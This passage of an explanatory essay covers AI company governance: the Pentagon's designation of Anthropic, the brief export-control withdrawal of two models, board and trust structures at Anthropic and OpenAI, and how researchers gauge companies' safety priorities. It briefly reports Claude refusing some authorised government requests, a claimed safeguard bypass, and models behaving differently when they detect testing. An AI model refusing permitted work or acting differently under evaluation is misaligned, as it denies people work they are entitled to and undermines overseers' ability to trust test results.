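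On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. The majority's reason was a reasonable fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised, according to Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The fear had some basis, because in 2025 a commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although Anthropic fixed the problem and nobody showed that it was deliberate. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026),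 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What did refusing cost?

The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, which Anthropic could easily afford to lose. But the company estimated that the full set of bans would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least twenty times as much. More than a hundred business customers contacted it, worried about the bans, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic says the designation has already cost it billions. These figures come from Anthropic, which is a party to the litigation, and Lin's early order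 in March suspended much of the punishment.

Refusal also had some benefits. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store that weekend, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The government also still needed the company. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model.

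Other suppliers have reason to worry because the penalty had so little to do with the size of the contract. Anthropic survived with fast-growing revenue and expensive lawyers, but a smaller company might have given in. Lin also found that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism rather than its private bargaining position. If other companies draw the same conclusion, they will object quietly or not at all, and the public will learn less about what the military asks for.

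Thayer (2026), defending the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of essential technology. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. This is a strong reason to let the Pentagon buy elsewhere, but it does not explain why a military contractor should have to stop using Claude in its payroll department.

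### The withdrawal of two models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get approval before any foreign national, including those inside the United States, used its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality on that scale, as Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explained, so it shut both models down for everyone.

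According to Anthropic, the government believed it had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that models already on sale posed the same risk. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House before the order. Amazon had mixed interests because it both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. Just Security also noted speculation that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute, though no public evidence settles this.

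On 26 June the department let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), and both models returned the next day.

Lawfare observed that the government had never before used export law to control access to an AI model. It had used the law mainly to keep advanced chips from China. Under the law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner counts as an export, even within the country, but lawyers doubt that using a model over the internet counts, since the user receives answers, not the model itself. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, quoted in Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*, said that export laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products". Anthropic did not raise this question in court before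 the order ended.

An executive order issued earlier that June had created a voluntary framework that gave the government up to 30 days with a new model before release, and had expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Critics see licensing in practice because a developer that sells worldwide cannot easily separate foreigners from Americans, so needing permission to serve foreigners means needing permission to sell at all. A company that has watched Commerce take a rival's models off the market will also hesitate to refuse a "voluntary" review. The Center for American Progress, on the left, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, likewise describes the later June order as the compulsory approval that the executive order had ruled out.

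"Licensing" may even be too generous a word, because an ordinary licensing system publishes its standards and allows appeals, so a company can work out how to pass. Amodei's proposal would let the government block a model only for four named kinds of risk, with protection against political favouritism. The June order set no comparable standard for other developers to meet. It showed that the government could halt a model within a day, which might prevent a disaster. But if companies cannot tell which safeguards would satisfy the government, they have more reason to invest in good relations with the White House than in safer models.

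### Money from foreign states

The wish to stay ahead of autocracies has also become a reason to accept investment from some of them. In 2024 Anthropic reportedly ruled out Saudi buyers for a stake that the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling, but a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, bought part of the stake. In July 2025 Wired published a memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He wrote that the region had more than $100 billion to invest and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without that money. He admitted that the decision would probably enrich dictators, but thought that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle for a business.

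Qatar's state fund joined Anthropic's next funding round, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, helped lead another in February 2026. MGX has also invested in OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI is helping build a large data centre in Abu Dhabi, and presents such projects as a way to spread AI built on democratic values.

Amodei distinguished between taking Gulf money and placing data centres in the Gulf, which would give authoritarian governments some control over compute. A small non-voting stake gives an investor little formal power, but Amodei acknowledged that a company hoping to raise more money in later rounds may find it harder to say no to its investors. Anthropic's stock-market listing has since given it other sources of capital, so necessity will be a weaker explanation if it keeps seeking money from Gulf states.

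### What Chinese developers gain

Chinese companies also want customers and prestige, but American chip controls make it harder for them to serve customers worldwide from their own data centres. Releasing a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, lets foreign users run the model on their own chips. It also reassures customers who would not send their data to China, and puts pressure on American companies to lower their prices. Alibaba can still charge for running its models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that openness attracted talented staff and that the advantage of secrecy was temporary. He said his company's main problem was the chip embargo, not money.

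The Chinese government directs its AI companies more openly than Washington directs American ones. Since 2023, developers have had to register chatbots offered to the Chinese public and pass a security assessment that covers political content. A 2025 government plan aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% adoption by 2027, which rewards developers more for making cheap, widely used models than for trying to reach AGI first. This is some evidence against the view that both states are racing to AGI, although Beijing could be pursuing both adoption and AGI, and would have reason to hide its pursuit of AGI.

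In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would restrict the deployment of certain models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps. The American order in June did restrict such use. The draft also exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licences for open-source exports. It would therefore leave most of the open-weight strategy intact while allowing Beijing to hold back its best models later.

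The American order may have helped that strategy. A technology industry source told Axios that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could switch it off (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). A business that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep running it on its own computers whatever either government decides.

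## Can a company's legal structure protect its public mission?

Most large American companies register in Delaware, so Delaware law governs what their directors may do. Shareholders elect the directors, who appoint and supervise the chief executive. Directors owe a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before deciding, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act for the company and its shareholders rather than for themselves.

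Directors' legal duties leave them room to be cautious. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made carefully and without a conflict of interest. A board that delays an AI model by three months can argue that an accident would cost the company more than the delay, and a judge is very unlikely to reassess that judgment.

Delaware law sets two limits on directors' freedom to pursue a public mission. When directors sell control of a company, courts generally expect them to get the best price for shareholders. Directors also may not openly treat profit as irrelevant. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a measure that the two controlling shareholders of Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, had adopted to limit the stake of eBay, a minority owner. They said the measure protected the site's community spirit, but the judge held that directors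 of a for-profit company cannot defend a policy that sacrifices shareholder value.

### What a public benefit corporation changes

Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public purpose in its charter. They can therefore turn down the highest bid for the company or openly give up profit. But the law does not specify how much weight to give each interest. A director satisfies this duty by making an informed, disinterested decision that at least some person of sound judgment would approve.

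Only shareholders can sue over how directors strike this balance. Someone injured by an AI model may have an ordinary claim for damages, but cannot ask a court to rule that the directors gave the public too little weight. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, either 2% or $2 million of its shares, whichever is less. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives Anthropic's closing share price on 20 November as $88.91. At that price, $2 million buys about 22,500 shares, which many investment funds could afford. OpenAI is not listed, so at its $852 billion valuation a group would need about $17 billion of its shares.

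The shareholders who can sue a public benefit corporation's directors for neglecting the public are also the people who profit from that neglect. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, found that such lawsuits have been very rare. It also reports scholars' doubts that this legal form adds much, since the business judgment rule already protects directors of ordinary companies who consider the public.

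Owners can also drop a company's public benefit corporation status. Since 2020, Delaware has by default required only the board's approval and a majority of shareholder votes to do so. Elon Musk's xAI started in 2023 as a benefit corporation under Nevada's similar law and had given up the status by May 2024, CNBC later reported. How well the status protects a mission therefore depends on the people who control the board and the votes.

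### Anthropic's five kinds of share

In its October 2026 filing, Anthropic divided ownership and control among five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, staff and founders | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
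| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

In the general vote, shareholders elect the other three directors and decide most other questions put to them. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of these votes.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. At first, the trust could choose one of the company's five directors, rising later to three, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Since February 2026, it has been able to choose four of seven. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose their own successors.

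In October the four trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; Ben Bernanke, a former central banker; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. The trustees' careers support his view, but they can hire experts, and someone used to saying no to powerful people may be more useful than another engineer.

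The extra votes for Anthropic's founders were new in 2026. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that they were meant to protect the company's leaders from outside shareholders. The founders must vote together on how to use the share that carries these votes. Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of them cannot agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

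Even then, outsiders could not take over quickly. The board would split into three groups whose members serve staggered three-year terms, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

### A dispute over one release

Suppose Anthropic's managers want to release a model and the trust's four directors think it is too dangerous.

The managers decide first whether to go ahead with the release. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly required managers to refer such a decision to the board. But a Delaware board can overrule its managers and dismiss the chief executive, so the four directors could stop the release if they heard about it in time and voted together.

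The founders' 50.1% would not help the managers here. It lets the founders elect only three directors, one short of a majority, and they cannot remove the trust's four. Shareholders also cannot normally order a board to sell a product.

Now suppose one of the four sides with the managers, so the board favours release by four votes to three. The trust could replace that director, but its "designated" seat has a special rule. According to TechCrunch's account, relayed in 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for that seat, or its removal of the director without cause, and put the question to an employee vote. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on the committee. If the designated director backed the managers and employees voted to keep that director, the release would go ahead.

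Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. That is true for the designated seat, and one seat is enough to change the majority. But the claim is too broad, because the trust alone controls its other three seats, and because blocking the trust's candidate is easier for the founders and employees than getting their own onto the board.

Anthropic's trust can stop company decisions only indirectly, although Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, credits it with the power to stop them. On matters that go to shareholders generally, the trust can use its share to vote only on directors, and Anthropic expressly denied the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026)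 points out. Trustees who disliked a release would have to persuade directors or replace them, and customers might already have the model by then.

An empty board seat can matter as much as any of these rules. One of the trust's directors resigned in May 2026, and the trust had still not filled the seat in late October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that the chief executive broke ties under the charter in force before the listing. While the seat was empty, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could therefore have won a vote even if every director the trust had chosen opposed him.

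### Who could abolish the trust?

Before the listing, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule or dissolve the trust. Anthropic itself said in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

The charter contained no such override when loops read it in October 2026, so any override had to be in the separate trust agreement, which Anthropic had not then published. The size of the supermajority matters a great deal now that the founders have 50.1% of the general vote. If the threshold were 75% of that vote, they would need only about half of the Class A votes to reach it.

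Changing the charter itself is harder because Delaware law, by default, requires approval from both the board and a majority of shareholder votes. The founders and a board united behind the trust could therefore each block the other's changes. Neither on its own could end Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation.

Someone also needs to hold the trustees to the trust's purpose. In an ordinary trust, beneficiaries can sue trustees who neglect them, but Anthropic's trust exists for a purpose and has no beneficiaries. According to the company's lawyers, the company and long-standing shareholders with a large enough stake can sue the trustees instead. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that shareholders might sue trustees who cost them money, but would be very unlikely to sue trustees who let through a profitable but dangerous product.

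### OpenAI, from charity to company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its directors had a duty to the charity's purpose and no shareholders to please. Donations could not pay for enough compute, so in 2019 OpenAI created a company that the nonprofit controlled and that could sell shares, with a cap on investors' profits. Staff moved to the company and received shares. OpenAI advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

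The board of OpenAI's nonprofit had almost complete formal power. On 17 November 2023, it dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft (Fortune, 2026), which had promised jobs to all of them. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

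OpenAI's board had an undoubted legal right to dismiss its chief executive, but it could not make the dismissal last a week. This is strong evidence that legal authority alone may not give a board control of a company. An independent review found that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about safety, although what happened remains disputed. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what OpenAI's staff would do if a board tried to stop a dangerous model, even though people often describe it as a defeat for AI safety.

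In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which its nonprofit would keep shares in the business but lose control of it. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, OpenAI dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control. The business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the corporation and can appoint and remove all its directors.

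The attorneys general attached conditions to their agreement not to object. Delaware requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. This is much stricter than the usual duty to balance the two. California's agreement lets the foundation's safety and security committee halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

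At OpenAI, an internal group assesses a model and makes a recommendation, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can then block the release. This is a clearer power than any that Anthropic's trustees have, because the committee can act without first replacing a director.

The structure's weak point is that most of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company that the foundation is supposed to restrain. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The conditions gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is one. The safety researcher Paul Christiano became the second in September 2026 and attends the company's board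 meetings without a vote.

Another advantage of OpenAI's arrangement is that a public official can enforce it. If the foundation's directors betrayed its charitable purpose, an attorney general could take them to court without owning shares. An attorney general's office can check whether the committee met, what it received and whether anyone overruled it, though it is not equipped to judge whether a model is safe.

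### Musk's lawsuit

Donors to a charity usually cannot sue over how it uses their gifts, because that job belongs to the attorney general. Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, nevertheless sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024, alleging that they had betrayed the nonprofit mission by pursuing profit with Microsoft's help. Musk also had a commercial interest in the case, since he owned a rival developer.

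Elon Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026 because he had sued too late. The decision did not settle whether OpenAI broke its founding promises, so neither side can fairly cite it as proof of its view. But the case does show one difficulty of enforcing a mission in court. OpenAI changed step by step over several years, and each time it gave an assurance that the mission was intact. A donor who believes such assurances may wait until it is too late to sue.

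### Where founders or a parent company decide

Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have no public benefit purpose in their charters and no outside body that chooses their directors. Their founders keep control through shares that carry extra votes.

At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta with roughly an eighth of the shares. Elon Musk moved SpaceX's legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Texas has since allowed listed companies to bar shareholders who own less than 3% of the shares from suing directors on the company's behalf. A 3% stake in a company of SpaceX's size is worth tens of billions of dollars.

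As a division of a larger company, Google DeepMind has even less independence. Its founders spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure that would have limited Google's control over their most powerful systems. Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. If Demis Hassabis, who heads the laboratory, wanted to hold back a model and Alphabet's chief executive disagreed, Hassabis could argue or resign.

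These companies will not necessarily be less careful. The business judgment rule gives their boards ample freedom to delay a model, and Zuckerberg could order a six-month delay at Meta more easily than anyone at Anthropic could. But if he chose to hurry, he could remove any director who objected. At OpenAI and Anthropic, someone other than the chief executive at least has a formal way to object.

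### How a mission drifts

Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, the economists who disputed Friedman's view of companies, also described how a company can lose its good intentions, a process they called amoral drift. Suppose a company avoids a harmful practice, and a bidder who plans to adopt it offers shareholders $10 a share more than the current price. A shareholder with one share would feel $50 worth of guilt if her decision alone determined whether the bid succeeded. But with so many shareholders, her chance of deciding the outcome is perhaps one in a thousand, so she weighs only five cents of guilt against the $10 gain and sells. Others reason the same way. The directors expect this, so they adopt the harmful practice themselves to keep the share price high and deter the bidder.

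Anthropic's founder share prevents a bidder from winning control by buying Class A shares. OpenAI's foundation chooses all the directors, which also prevents a bidder from buying control. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that both companies guarded against the wrong people. It applies the idea of amoral drift to "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who have a large financial stake in a company and whom the company cannot do without.

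Owning shares gives employees more reason to take risks. An engineer paid only a salary would lose a job if the company failed and gain little if it doubled in value, and so has reason to prefer caution. An engineer with shares would gain a great deal if the value doubled. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, employees were waiting to sell shares at a price that valued the company at more than $80 billion, up from $29 billion earlier that year, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Investors alone could not have reversed the board's decision, but employees could because little of the company would have remained if they left.

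The chapter presents its account of those days as speculation. Employees may have acted from loyalty, or from anger at a board that barely explained itself. The theory is better at predicting who has power than how they will use it. At a company like Anthropic, where many people joined for the sake of safety, a threat to resign could also protect the mission. For the same reason, nobody can say in advance whether the employees' vote on the designated director is a safeguard. They would be voting on a colleague's judgment about danger while holding shares whose price might depend on the outcome.

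Suppliers have leverage over Anthropic even without voting rights. Seven chip and cloud companies, including suppliers, bought $26 billion of non-voting Anthropic shares alongside the public offering. AMD had earlier agreed to invest up to $5 billion as Anthropic received and used its chips. It paid half at the listing, and the rest still depends on those milestones. If Anthropic slowed its expansion for safety reasons, that money would arrive later or not at all. Zinner stresses that such contracts are not evidence that any supplier has put pressure on Anthropic. Suppliers may not need to if Anthropic's managers already know that slowing down would put the money at risk.

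Customers add to the pull, because no arrangement of share classes can oblige them to keep paying for last year's model.

### Can control pay for restraint?

The best reply to the theory is that secure control lets a company lose money for a purpose. Meta's virtual reality division lost more than $70 billion between late 2020 and the end of 2025. Shareholders complained, and at one point in 2022 the company had lost about two thirds of its market value in little over a year. Zuckerberg cut staff but kept the project going. With the same control, a founder as committed to safety as he was to virtual reality could accept a very long delay.

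On average, investors do not seem to suffer when founders keep control through shares with extra votes. Jay Ritter, a finance professor whose figures Lichtenberg cites, found that technology companies that listed with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years. Companies with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders with the best prospects can probably insist on keeping control, so the extra votes may not have caused the gains.

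But control only makes it easier for the founders to do what they want, and they have money at stake too. Anthropic's co-founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. Each has pledged to give away 80%, which would leave each of them with about $4 billion. The trustees are better placed in this respect because they have no financial stake.

A foundation that controls a company can also push it to move faster. In October 2025 the foundation that controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk pushed out most of the company's board because it wanted a faster response to competitors. The OpenAI Foundation could one day likewise decide that a cautious chief executive is too slow.

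The objection to all these arrangements is that someone who cannot be voted out may be wrong. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board with authority over the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory, and several American states responded by selling almost $1 billion of their investments in Unilever. The legal scholar Jesse Fried told Fortune that the board's members could do as they liked, whatever it cost Unilever, and "couldn’t easily be removed".

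Shareholders who lose their votes lose one way to hold managers accountable for profit. This hurts them but matters much less to the public, because the public never had a vote and investors seldom use theirs to demand slower growth. The more serious problem for the public is that Anthropic's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation's board each choose their own members. An elected attorney general can at least take the Foundation's board to court, but the only parties known to have a right to sue Anthropic's trustees are the company they oversee and its larger shareholders.

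## How do researchers find out what a company puts first?

Outsiders can read a company's promises and use its products, but they seldom see managers choose between a launch date and another month of testing. If a model comes out on time, outsiders can't tell whether its testers found nothing wrong or managers overruled them. Researchers therefore infer the company's priorities from what they can see, such as published papers, survey answers and financial filings.

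### Counting research papers

A company that cares about a problem will probably study it, so some researchers count what companies publish. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had at least one author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or one of six American universities. Most came from OpenAlex, a public database. It contains nothing by Anthropic, so the researchers added papers from Anthropic's website, and they also added some from OpenAI's.

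To find the work on safety and reliability, the researchers first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "risk", "bias" and "testing", which kept about half of the papers. They then used an OpenAI language model to narrow those down to 1,178 and sort each into one of eight subjects, such as privacy or alignment (making a model behave as people intend). When a paper had authors from several institutions, each institution got credit only for its share of the authors.

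About 16% of the companies' generative AI research concerned safety and reliability, compared with 12% at the universities. But the companies increasingly concentrated on training models to behave well and testing them in the laboratory before release. Strauss and colleagues also searched all the papers for areas where AI in everyday use could do serious harm, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with these areas. Six company papers covered behaviour such as flattery and persuasion, and none covered addiction or emotional attachment.

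Universities sell no chatbots, yet they neglected these subjects almost as much as the companies did, which weakens the case that profit explains the gap. Universities may lack data, since only the companies can see how millions of people use their products. Strauss and colleagues also attribute part of the pattern to researchers' concern about future catastrophes.

The details fit a commercial explanation better. Compared with universities, companies devoted twice the share of their papers to accuracy (1.6%), which customers care about, but only about a third of the share to misinformation (0.5%), which mostly hurts other people. But those percentages represent only 24 and 8 company papers, and they depend on a keyword search. The listed search terms for medicine were "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so the search might miss a paper about patients.

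Published papers are also a poor guide to what a company does in private. Google DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues cite a report that it was holding research back for competitive reasons. A company could also study addiction closely and withhold the results to avoid lawsuits, or publish a lot of safety research mainly to attract staff and customers. The number of papers is better evidence of what a company lets others learn, which matters in itself because other companies can't use a secret safety method to protect their users.

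How far companies dominate AI research depends on the measure. In this sample, they wrote about 30% of the papers but received 60% of the citations. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that companies produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, up from 60% in 2023. University researchers therefore mostly study models that companies built. They also have less information about those models than before, because developers became less open in 2025 after becoming more open in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

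### Grading the companies

Scorecards combine many kinds of evidence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. One indicator is whether a company has run controlled trials to see how much its model helps people do harm, and none of the nine had done so for its current flagship model.

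Seven outside experts read the evidence the institute had collected up to 3 June 2026 and gave grades from A to F in the areas they knew. They decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The overall score is the average of the six areas, on a scale where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0. The table shows the overall score alongside three of the areas. "Current harms" covers safety tests, safeguards, military use and reported incidents, and "existential safety" covers preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

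| Company | Overall score | Current harms | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | C- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | C- | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

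Information sharing makes up a sixth of the index's score, so the index directly rewards disclosure. Averaging only the other published letter grades lowers every company's score slightly but keeps the top four in the same order.

Grades in the other areas also depend on disclosure, which is the bigger difficulty. A company that tested its models carefully but published nothing would get a poor grade for testing. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

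The grades for current harms come closest to measuring results, and companies rank differently on them. Z.ai and Alibaba have published no safety framework, yet both did better than Meta. Even these grades measure safety imperfectly, since a company with a billion users will have more reported accidents than one with a million. Test results can also mislead. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a model that passes may behave differently with customers.

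Disclosure can also lower a company's score. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers had finished their safety tests only after its own staff were widely using the model, and the index criticises it for this. Four of the nine companies did not answer the survey, so they made no such admission.

Some indicators measure agreement with the institute as much as safety. One is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025, which called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A careful company could reasonably oppose that ban. One of the graders also runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

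The Future of Life Institute says openly that it wants its grades to pressure companies through their reputations. If that works, companies will have more reason to improve what the graders can see, and the grades may become a worse guide to everything else.

### Reading a prospectus

A false statement in a prospectus can cost a company a great deal, so filings are generally more reliable than press releases. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, noted that the discussion of risks makes up about 30% of the document. The risks include catastrophes, lost jobs and AI agents that go rogue. The length is due in large part to securities law, so it doesn't necessarily show that danger dominates the company's thinking.

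American rules require a company that sells shares to the public to describe the material factors that make the investment risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. If the filing omits or misstates such a fact, buyers who lose money can sue the company under the Securities Act of 1933 without proving that it meant to mislead them. Lawyers add warnings freely because an extra one takes only a paragraph and may defeat a lawsuit worth billions.

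The same law explains the filing's omissions, because a harm to outsiders belongs there only if it might cost investors money, for instance through a lawsuit or lost customers. Chakravorti found that the filing mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the erosion of workers' skills, and proposed that Anthropic publish a second document on the harms to everyone else.

Chakravorti also keeps a register of 103 AI risks and suggests comparing it with the filing to find which risks the filing omits. Some entries concern other organisations' systems, such as a Dutch algorithm that wrongly flagged people for fraud, so their absence from the filing is weak evidence of Anthropic's priorities.

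Researchers learn more from comparing what a company tells different audiences than from counting words. For example, Anthropic has given contrasting accounts of recursive self-improvement to the public and to investors. Researchers cannot tell from these accounts which message guides the company's decisions.

### Evidence from inside

Internal messages and budgets are the best evidence of why managers made a particular decision. They usually become public through lawsuits, leaks or former employees, none of which gives a representative sample. A plaintiff's lawyer will quote the most damaging message out of thousands, and satisfied employees seldom contact reporters. Staff with something to report may also keep quiet for fear of losing their jobs. Of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy.

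Researchers can also compare a company's promises with its later actions, which can show what it gives up under pressure, but this method doesn't work for a company that made no promises. Formal models such as Gan's show which choices would be profitable under stated assumptions, though not what any company's leaders want. Interviews with lobbyists and officials can uncover influence that left no written record, but interviewees may exaggerate or hide their part in it.

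### What does the public want?

To show that a company's decisions went against the public interest, researchers need some account of what the public interest is, even if they have a complete record of the decisions. Polls are the cheapest way to get such an account.

- **Gallup, spring 2025, 3,128 American adults.** The poll offered a choice between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. The result was 80% for the rules and 9% for speed.
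- **Pew Research Center, June 2025, 5,023 American adults.** Asked how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life, 50% were more concerned than excited and 10% more excited than concerned. About six in ten wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.
- **Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025, 2,000 American adults.** On superhuman AI, 64% thought that nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. About 5% favoured fast development without regulation.

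Random error in samples this large is only two or three percentage points, so it cannot explain such lopsided results. The wording could explain part of them. Gallup told respondents that safety would mean slower progress, but not that it could delay a cure or give China the lead. The institute asked about AI that is "proven safe", which is hard to oppose. The polls also came before the advances of 2026, which may have changed people's minds. Most importantly, no pollster asked how much slower AI should develop, and someone who accuses a company of going too fast needs to know that.

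Economists instead estimate what people would gain or lose. American government agencies value preventing one death at about $13 million, a figure based largely on the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. The economist Charles Jones used such values in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) and concluded that spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing the risk could be justified, even without counting the benefits to future generations. For the United States, that would be roughly $300 billion a year.

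This method's advantage over a poll is that it gives an amount. But the amount depends on guesses about how likely a disaster is and how much the spending would reduce the danger. The method is also much less useful for questions about democracy, because people aren't paid extra to live without fair elections.

Citizens can also settle the question themselves by discussing it and voting. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting rules. A well-run exercise lets people consider trade-offs that a poll leaves out, but whoever runs it chooses the question. Anthropic, for example, asked how a chatbot should behave but not how fast the company should build the next one.

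### Does a company spend too little on safety?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed several ways to track what developers do, including how they divide their compute. Anthropic is a good test case because it has published a figure for its own compute. It estimated that safety work used about 6% of the compute it devoted to AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

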